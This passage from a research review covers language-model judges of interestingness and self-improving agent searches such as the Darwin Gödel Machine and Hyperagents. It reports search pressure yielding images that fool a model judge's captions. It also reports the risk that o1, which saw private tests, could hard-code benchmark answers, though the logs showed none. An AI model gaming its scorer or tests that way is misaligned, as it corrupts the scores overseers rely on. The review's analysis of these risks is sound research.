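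The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rated each statement from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark) without seeing the theorem's name. The alternative was a weighted sum of 15 simple features available as soon as someone has proved the theorem, such as the lengths of the statement and proof and the number of branches of mathematics the proof draws on.

| Basis for the ranking | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
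|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Judge, from the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge scored higher than any one feature but lower than all 15 combined. This comparison favours the features because Gangloff fitted their weights to mathematicians' choices, while the judge had no such training, and because they included facts about the proof, which the judge had not seen. When the judge also saw the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on listed ones. Combining the two still added between 0.014 and 0.041 to the judge's own score. A designer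 who already has a model judge could get this gain with very little computation, though someone would first need to find features that work outside mathematics.

Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on the lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. Simple recall of famous statements doesn't fit the pattern, because the lead was about as large on the undergraduate syllabus as on the lists of landmarks. The judge also had no lead on named theorems, which are famous almost by definition. On 1,418 papers posted after its release, which it could not have read, it was slightly better at picking out the results that authors stated in their introductions than on older papers.

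Knowing the canon helps a judge recognise the kind of result that mathematicians already value, but it may help less with new results, which are not yet in the canon. In a harder test, a language model wrote dull variants of real theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and the judge had to pick out the original from each group. It did so in 45% of groups, compared with 26% expected from guessing. This test is much closer to what a scorer does in an open-ended search, where it has to detect when the latest candidate is a slight variation on something better.

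Both judges in the study, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, date from 2024. GPT-5.4 scored 18 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on Tong and colleagues' citation test, which suggests that a current model would do better on theorems too, and the features might then add less. The labels also reflect interest imperfectly. A theorem can get onto a syllabus because it is easy to teach, or get a name because a well-known mathematician proved it. But these distortions affect the three labels differently, so a pattern that appears in all three probably reflects something about the theorems.

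One such pattern supports the idea that people share a notion of what is interesting, which models could absorb. A single set of weights on the features kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately for each label. Mathematicians' tastes did not differ distinctly by branch, and individual authors deviated only slightly from the common pattern. However, mathematicians share a training and a literature, so agreement among them doesn't show that people in general agree.

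### Picbreeder with models in place of people

Unlike these tests, an experiment by Earle and colleagues put the judge inside a search, where each choice affects what it will see next. They rebuilt Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures, with vision-language models as the visitors. In each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro saw 100 pictures from the archive, including the top-rated, the newest and some random ones. It could branch from one of these or start afresh. It then chose parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations and published one picture with a title. Separate instances of the model rated the archive. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran every version of the experiment with six random seeds.

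They compared the resulting archives with the historical human one and with archives bred by purely random choices, using four measures:

- Object match takes 1,824 common nouns, finds the picture that best fits each noun according to an embedding model, and averages the fit.
- Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures' embeddings spread.
- Semantic coverage does the same for the embeddings of one-sentence captions, which Gemini writes.
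- Tree balance describes the family tree of published pictures. It is low when most branches grow from a few favourites.

| Archive | Object match | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
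| Model remembering ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Model remembering the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model with 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the standard version, where the model's memory held one previous step, the archive depicted common objects almost as well as the human archive but was hardly more varied than the random one. The model kept branching from the same few pictures, and the archives filled with dozens of small variations on a fox or a fishbone. Earle and colleagues call this "stubborn favoritism". It persisted even when all the choices within a session were random and the model controlled only the branching and the ratings.

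People seem to have dropped one idea more readily than the model did when they saw the beginnings of another. On the original site, for example, the published ancestors of one car were a face, an eye and a frog, while the ancestors of a car in a model-run archive were an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

The prompt may have caused some of this narrowness. It told the model that its goal was to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects, a goal the original site never set. Under that instruction, a model evolving an image towards a car could reasonably pass over one that was starting to resemble a frog. The instruction probably also helped the object match. The experiment therefore compares people following their own interests with a model given a rather broad objective, and a prompt without an objective might produce a different archive.

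Giving the model more memory did not reliably make its archive more varied. With no memory, it published the same picture again and again. Letting it see one previous step largely fixed that, but with ten steps the archive became less varied than a random one, and several runs produced huge numbers of nearly identical soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when the model could see the whole session, but that version also added a prompt warning against publishing anything redundant or boring, which may explain the recovery better than the extra memory does.

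Replacing a quarter of the model's actions during breeding with random ones was more useful. It increased both kinds of coverage without reducing the object match, though the pictures looked less refined. When more of the actions were random, recognisable objects became rarer.

Using a newer model did not solve the problem either. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. An open-ended search needs a model that can both recognise what people like and judge when to move on, and newer models may get better at the first without getting better at the second.

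### A thousand personas and a misleading score

Picbreeder had many users with different habits, including one who made mostly clean, simple shapes. To imitate this variety, Earle and colleagues had a language model write up to 1,000 short personas and randomly assigned one to each session. Some personas acted like a coal miner looking for a gem, and others wanted the visual equivalent of the smell of cinnamon. With all 1,000 personas, semantic coverage reached 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730.

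The difference is well within the error of 0.013. Even a tie would be remarkable if the score were a sound measure, but it may not measure what it appears to. Between 10% and 20% of these archives consisted of busy, mostly grey patterns that the researchers could not interpret, and such patterns were almost absent from the other versions.

Pictures that don't depict anything could have raised the coverage score because of how the program calculates it. The program picks 100 captions, each as far as possible from those already picked, and then finds how large the circles around them must be to include every caption in the archive. That size is the score, so it depends on outliers. Gemini has to caption even the pictures that depict nothing, and it might describe one grey pattern as rippling water and a very similar one as a circuit board, which would put their captions far apart. In an archive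 of 2,000 pictures, 10% to 20% of them is 200 to 400, enough to supply all 100 chosen captions and still leave outliers that enlarge the circles.

Object match would not reveal the problem, because it uses only the best picture for each noun, so the other pictures can be poor without lowering the score. Tree balance doesn't help much either, since random choices gave the highest value.

Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial attacks, such as images that fool classifiers. They suspect that sessions with different personas kept reworking the same pictures until they satisfied several personas at once. A single picture might then pass for jealousy, a siren and television interference. To test this, they suggest captioning each picture several times and measuring how much the captions vary. The captions for a picture of a fox, for example, should be much the same each time.

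Semantic coverage measures how varied a model's descriptions are, which matches the variety of the pictures only when the pictures have a clear meaning. Although the search was not trying to maximise semantic coverage, the personas' preferences were enough to fill part of the archive with pictures that the model could read almost anything into. This is direct evidence against the premise that a model's judgement stays sound under selection pressure. A person looking through the archive would have noticed the problem at once, and Earle and colleagues recommend studies with human judges.

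Tong and colleagues deliberately trained a second model to propose research ideas that their citation judge would rank highly. They report that its ideas have higher potential impact than those of the models they started from. New ideas have no citations yet, so this result also depends on someone's judgement of their promise, and a model can learn to write abstracts that sound important.

### Similar answers from different models

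Using several different models may reduce the effect of any one model's biases. Mishra and colleagues found that a pool of four models reproduced the spread of people's ratings as closely as another group of people did, although no single model came as close.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 real requests that allow many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, even with settings that encourage variety. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Almost all the metaphors about time said that it is a river or a weaver, and most said that it is a river.

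Answers to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this only helps to calibrate the scale. Any two answers to the same request will look fairly similar because they share a topic. A better baseline would be the similarity between 50 people's answers to the same request, and quite a few of those people might also think of a river. Models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases word for word, which is more telling. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

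These results concern writing, but models that write alike may well judge alike too. Gangloff's two judges, for instance, came from different companies, yet their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.895. If the model that proposes artefacts and the model that scores them share habits, the scorer may mistake a cliché for a good idea, and adding a third model with the same habits would not correct the error.

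Jiang and colleagues also tested models as judges. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models and from reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The scores matched people less well on answers of similar quality and on answers that people disagreed about. Some of this drop is inevitable, because any two measures correlate less over a narrower range, and an average is less certain when raters disagree. But open-ended search needs a scorer most in these cases, when it must choose between several reasonable candidates and one of them appeals strongly to a few people and not at all to the rest. On Picbreeder, a single visitor who liked such a picture could branch from it, whereas a judge that predicts the average rating would probably reject it.

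### Interest as compression progress

A rival account does without human taste. Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the early 1990s that a learner should seek out whatever improves its own understanding. In his later versions of the idea, improvement means compression. Let L be the number of bits needed to describe the learner's model of the world, plus the number needed to describe all its data with the help of that model. The interest of a new object is the saving it makes possible:

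compression progress = L before learning from the object − L after

Suppose a learner's data take up 10,000 bits. The learner then encounters an object that reveals a rule, which takes 200 bits to state and shrinks the data to 6,000 bits. The rule and the shortened data together take 6,200 bits, so the progress is 3,800 bits. Random static offers no progress, however surprising it is, because no rule shortens it, and a pattern the learner has already mastered offers none either. The measure therefore doesn't reward a learner for watching a noisy screen, and it makes interest depend on what the learner already knows.

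A learner finds out how much compression progress an object offers only after learning from it, but a search needs that information beforehand. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) try to fix this by redefining interest as expected future progress and asking whether past progress can predict it.

Imagine searching for ever shorter descriptions of some data by allowing more and more complex models of it. Most of the time, extra complexity in the model saves only as many bits as it costs. Now and then the search discovers real structure, and the total length drops. If the last drop came at complexity m and the search has now reached complexity t without another, the chance of a further drop is roughly

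P(further drop) ≈ 2^−(t − m)

up to a factor that grows much more slowly. Each additional bit of complexity without progress halves the chance, so after ten such bits it is about a thousandth of what it was. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. This conflicts with many practical methods, which favour the tasks where a learner's recent progress has been largest.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked the pattern by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.5 billion programs in all. As the theory predicts, the longer progress on a program's output had stalled, the less progress was still to come. This supports the practical rule of working on whatever has yielded an insight most recently.

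The account has difficulties of its own, several of which Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge:

- The proofs use running times so long that no physical computer could reach them. The experiments are feasible, but their programs are tiny.
- A learner could try to predict its own progress from experience, but the target moves as it learns, and each training example may cost a full training run. When progress does come, it is hard to tell which piece of data caused it.
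- The formula depends on assumptions about what kinds of data the world contains. It holds for two of the three they analyse. Under the third, which favours data that programs can produce quickly, the expected progress is close to zero.

This dependence on assumptions makes human taste relevant again. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that an experienced learner would have different expectations for different material, for example that a mathematical proof will reward longer study than a noisy recording. Such expectations could come from a language model's judgements of which subjects are rich. A search would then combine the two accounts, using the model to choose where to look and compression progress to decide when to stop.

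Compression progress also doesn't measure whether anyone cares about what is learned. The timetables of an imaginary bus network could give a learner steady progress for years. Physics and mathematics might provide progress for longer, but a search with a limited budget may end before the timetables run out of structure. Gangloff's measures of later use included a related quantity, the amount of text the library saves by stating a theorem once instead of repeating its proof wherever it is needed. As a group, these measures were worse than the judge or the other features at predicting which theorems mathematicians single out, and adding them to the other features made no real difference.

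### Whether human taste sets a ceiling

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object mainly that models of interestingness limit discovery to what people can appreciate. As they see it, *OMNI*'s method picks what a human would want to learn next. An artificial learner has different knowledge and learns differently, so its best next step may be one a person would find dull. A language model also cannot inspect its own internals to see where it is about to make progress. In areas no human has explored, it may be unable to tell a promising path from a dead end.

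The objection that human taste puts a ceiling on search is plausible, but taste limits each step of a search more directly than it limits where the search can end up. Picbreeder's users reached the Skull by choosing other shapes they liked, so none of them had to appreciate a skull in advance. Science has likewise reached ideas that would have baffled the people who began it, and tastes changed from one generation to the next along the way. Human taste would permanently block a discovery only if every path to it passed through something that looked worthless to people at the time. Such discoveries may well exist, but they are hard to count.

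Evidence on whether interest leads to discovery is encouraging but limited. Tong and colleagues' judges can often tell which of two papers later researchers will cite more. Gangloff's judge had the harder task of predicting which theorems within a paper later authors would cite, and its AUROC was only 0.591. Predictions based on two of the original authors' choices, whether to state a result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem or a proposition, reached 0.625. Both tests also define success by citations, so a paper that everyone ignored counts as a failure even if it could lead to an important discovery.

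Recent achievements in mathematics don't settle the question either. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Claude, largely on its own, wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. As Gangloff notes, both models worked towards fixed objectives. People had decided long before that these problems were worth solving.

Mathematical definitions are a better test, because a definition is often valuable only for the theorems it later makes possible. The judge did little better than guessing at identifying the definitions that Mathlib's contributors had marked as important, with an AUROC of 0.549. Simple features available when someone writes a definition reached 0.609, and measures of its later use reached 0.677. The human origin of the judge's taste is probably not the cause, since the simple features also did badly. The information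 needed to predict importance may not exist when a definition is new, in which case no scorer could do well, including one that estimates future compression.

Gangloff suggests keeping definitions provisionally and judging them by their use. An open-ended search could treat other artefacts the same way, keeping some that its judge rates poorly in the archive long enough to produce descendants. The random actions in the Picbreeder experiment had a similar effect because they let through pictures the model would not have chosen. When one in four actions was random, the archive became more varied with little downside.

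## Open-ended search over agent designs

Problem-solving programs are attractive material for open-ended search because a computer can test them by running them, whereas only an observer can say whether a picture or a theorem is interesting. An agent design is the code, prompts, tools and workflow that let a foundation model act. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls this the scaffold and distinguishes methods that rewrite it from methods that retrain the model. Searches over agent designs rewrite the scaffold and leave the model's weights unchanged. Unlike a picture, an agent that programs well can work on its own code, because writing an agent is a programming task.

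### A fixed model that writes new agents

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used GPT-4 as a "meta agent" to write agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Each agent was a Python function that took a question, queried GPT-3.5 any number of times and returned an answer.

The archive started with hand-designed agents, such as one that makes the model reason step by step and one that makes it criticise and revise its answer. In each round, the meta agent saw the whole archive with its scores and was prompted to propose an "interestingly new" agent. The meta agent described an idea, wrote the code and checked it twice for novelty. The program then ran the new agent on validation questions, gave the meta agent up to five chances to fix errors, and added the agent to the archive with its score. The meta agent's judgement of what is interesting therefore influenced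 its proposals, but no scorer removed dull agents afterwards.

After 30 rounds in each of four subjects, the best agents outscored the best hand-designed ones in reading comprehension (79.4 against 65.8) and mathematics (53.4% against 39.0%). The gains on science and general-knowledge questions were only three or four points, which is about the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge these questions needed, and that no workflow could supply it.

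Hu and colleagues also traced how the best agent for a set of logic puzzles came about. This agent refined its answers using several kinds of feedback. The ideas behind this had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12, in agents that did not score highly at the time. They regard these earlier agents as stepping stones.

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested whether the archive helped. They ran the same kind of search on the same four subjects and varied which earlier agents the meta agent saw.

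| Agents shown to the meta agent | Average test score of the best agent |
|---|---|
| All earlier ones, as in the original method | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting agents | 55.9 |
| The seven best so far | 55.2 |

All three versions beat the best starting agent, which averaged 49.0, but showing the meta agent all its earlier designs was worse than showing it none. Choosing the seven best worked slightly better than ignoring earlier designs when tested on the questions used for the search, but not on the test questions. These are averages of three runs that varied a lot, so the ranking of those two versions could easily change. Still, accumulated discoveries brought no clear benefit. El and colleagues also calculated that a designed agent would repay the cost of the search after about 15,000 questions on two of the subjects and never on the other two.

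The results don't contradict the story of the logic puzzles, because one agent can build on others even if a fresh start would have done as well. But they suggest that a model gains little from reading a long archive. An archive can also supply the code that the next agent starts from, which is closer to how Picbreeder and POET use theirs.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses its archive this way and removes the separate meta agent. It is named after a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Goedel Machines* (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a language model with a set of tools, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding problems.

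The search starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each of the 80 iterations then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, examines the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
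3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the benchmark SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. The program discards the rest.

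For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor rises steeply with the score around 50%, and the second falls with each child. With three agents in the archive, for example:

| Agent's score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Chance of selection |
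|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 11% |

The best agent is not the most likely parent here, because the search has already tried four variations of it. The weakest agent still has a real chance of being chosen. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it measures how little the search has explored from an agent, not how different the agent is from the others, so two nearly identical agents could both receive the full bonus.

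A benchmark scores the agents, and no model rates how interesting they are, although the paper describes the search as producing interesting new ones. o1 proposes changes, and any agent that still works enters the archive. The open-ended part of the method is therefore the archive, which keeps poor agents and lets the search return to them. The goal is fixed, and a score can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended version would have to develop new tasks along with the agents.

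Benchmark scoring solves an old problem with self-modifying programs, their reliance on a person to judge the results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

### What the archive contributed

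Zhang and colleagues ran the search on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%.

These gains came from changes that a programmer might have made but that the designers had not listed in advance. The agent could now view selected lines of a file and replace a particular passage instead of overwriting the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

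To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes all the others | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the agents improve but the agent that modifies them doesn't, as in the method of Hu and colleagues. This version did well at first and then slowed. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of this version's, which suggests that better coding agents did become better at changing themselves.

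The version without an archive barely improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve at all on Polyglot. This comparison is harsh because that version must continue from its newest agent even when the latest change made it much worse. The version in the third row is a fairer test of stepping stones, because it keeps the archive and can always return to the best agent, but never branches from a weaker one. The gap of about ten points between this version and the full system is the best evidence here that weaker agents are worth keeping.

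The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent shows how this can happen. At iterations 4 and 56, an agent in its lineage scored lower than its parent. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both of these ancestors.

The exact sizes of these gaps may not be reliable, because the paper gives only one score for each reduced version. Spending also differed, even though the versions ran for the same number of iterations. A single SWE-bench run of the full system took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or an archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues did repeat the full Polyglot search three times, with fairly stable results that averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

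Choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks also inflates its score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was about 16 points on the full benchmark, compared with 24 on the 50 tasks. The same check isn't possible for SWE-bench because the 200 tasks used for the final score include those that guided the search.

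Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, analyse a more extreme form of this problem. For example, a learner that fits curves to data might add a higher power of x to its formula whenever this improves the fit. Without a limit, the formula eventually becomes flexible enough to fit noise, and a good fit is then no evidence that it will predict new data well. They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps the usual guarantees of learning from data if and only if the flexibility of everything it could turn itself into stays bounded. Their remedy is to accept a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps flexibility under a cap that depends on the amount of data. The proof assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, and nobody has a measure of flexibility for a coding agent. The cap is therefore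 hard to apply in practice, though separate validation data are easier to arrange.

Two other results suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine did more than fit its benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. In step 2, o1 also saw the benchmark's private tests, so it could have undermined all of these scores by suggesting hard-coded answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

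### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores because its designers assume that an agent that codes well will also modify itself well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, a similar system in which the best agent so far always writes the next one (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026), the figures were 0.44 and 0.27. A correlation of 0.29 means that an agent's score explains only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

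Their alternative is to judge an agent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is simply the share of tests that the clade has passed:

estimated potential of a = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests taken by a and its descendants

Suppose each agent has taken 60 tests. Agent A passed 24, but its two children passed 12 each. Agent B passed 18, and its children passed 27 and 30.

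| Agent | Own score | Clade's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24/60 = 40% | 48/180 = 27% |
| B | 18/60 = 30% | 75/180 = 42% |

A has a higher score than B, but B's clade scores higher than A's, so which one is the better parent depends on which score is used. Biologists likewise distinguish an animal that is strong from one that has strong offspring.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues built this estimate into a search called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. At each step, it either creates a new agent or runs one more test on an existing one, so it doesn't have to run 50 tests on an agent that fails the first nine. It chooses agents by Thompson sampling, using a random guess at each one's success rate. Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of a clade's potential would be enough to reproduce Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but a running search has only the rough estimate above. The proof assumes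 that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources.

The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the researchers removed the tests most directly tied to the outcome. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the advantage there is much smaller. Part of this advantage may also come from the search itself, because an agent with a promising clade gets more children, and the best of many children tends to score higher than the best of a few.

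In a direct comparison, all three systems started from the same agent and ran 800 tests. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the best agent reached 56.7% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% with the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% with SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through. The difference between the first two is two tasks. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. Low-scoring agents can have successful descendants, as the dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run had already suggested, and these experiments show that the search can partly predict which ones will. But they don't yet show that using these predictions produces a much better final agent.

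### Hyperagents

Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the agents cannot change it. The method also relies on agents getting better at modifying themselves as they get better at coding. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not get better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, address both limits by putting a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent solves the problems, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with only the instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as before, and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed in the main experiments.

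They tested the system on two tasks at once, in five runs of 100 iterations each. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which calls for jumping. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

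| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
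| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement in the agent's judgement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. According to one agent's stored notes, it recognised 38% of accepted papers and 88% of rejected ones and was right 63% of the time, which implies an even split between the two. If the test set has a similar split, an agent that always answered "accept" in the right format would score about 0.5. On that assumption, judgement improved by about 0.2. The human-made reviewer's score lies within the confidence interval.

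The same problem affects the ablations. A median of zero on paper review means most runs of that version never produced a usable answer, so the comparison mostly shows which versions fixed the format. The robot task is somewhat more informative, because both reduced versions made some progress but scored well below the full system. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report the differences as significant, but with five runs per version, an exact two-sided form of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. The intervals are therefore a better guide.

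The most demanding comparison is with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose improvement step the researchers had rewritten for each task. Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was significant. In the robot task, hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted system often found rewards that only made it stand tall. On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267, slightly below the 0.307 that the original Darwin Gödel Machine had reached. An editable improvement procedure seems to do about as well as one that experts have tailored to the task, without the need for experts to adapt it.

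Some of the hyperagents' changes were to the improvement process itself. They added a log that compared scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that an earlier agent was the most accurate on papers but too harsh, while a later one was better balanced but less accurate, and proposed combining their strengths.

To see whether such habits carry over, the researchers moved agents from these runs to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations.

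| What they transferred | Gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that the search had improved the procedure for making agents as well as the agents themselves. It is less clear how general the improvement is, because the starting agent again scored zero due to its format, and a meta agent that had learnt to look for this fault would have a large advantage. When the meta agent could also change itself and the search had 200 iterations, the score reached 0.610 from a fresh start and 0.640 with transfer, but the difference was not significant. Transfer saved time more clearly than it raised the final score. Another run started from a working human-made grader, which had no format fault to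 repair, and raised the test score from 0.670 to 0.700.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", because the tasks, models, scoring and choice of parents were all fixed. In preliminary experiments, they also let hyperagents modify how the search chooses parents.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to optimisation algorithms. One agent edits the algorithm's code, and a second edits the instructions of both agents. The search chooses parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Starting from a naive template, it found algorithms that beat human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. The artefact is an algorithm rather than an agent, but its score still comes from a benchmark.

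### Whether better designs survive better models

By late 2026, the scores are mostly of historical interest, because models have improved so much that many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved. Later in 2025, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, which had scored 20.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 40% of their 60 SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5-mini, a small model. After some adjustment by hand, it solved 53.2% of the full benchmark before any search, more than the 50.0% that two weeks of evolution had achieved, though on a different set of tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also thought it likely that models had seen SWE-bench in training, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

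Switching to a new model can thus improve an agent as much as searching over designs. Design search is still worthwhile if the two gains add up. Several experiments tested this by combining an evolved design with a model that had not been used to evaluate that design during the search.

| Search and benchmark | Model during search | New model | Comparison | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, logic puzzles | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet (2024) | 39.3% (best hand-made design) | 48.3%, 39.7%, 38.7% |
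| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% (starting agent) | 59.5% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% (starting agent) | 33.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% (starting agent) | 33.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% (starting agent) | 36.8% |
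| Huxley-Gödel Machine, unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 48.3% (best hand-made agent) | 47.8% |

The evolved design tripled a newer model's score on SWE-bench, but the gain almost vanished on Polyglot. Zhang, Hu and colleagues nevertheless present both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise. Of the three designs that Hu and colleagues transferred to the strongest model, only one clearly beat a simple hand-made method. The last row provides little evidence either way, because the hand-made agent ran on a different model and the starting agent has no score with GPT-5.

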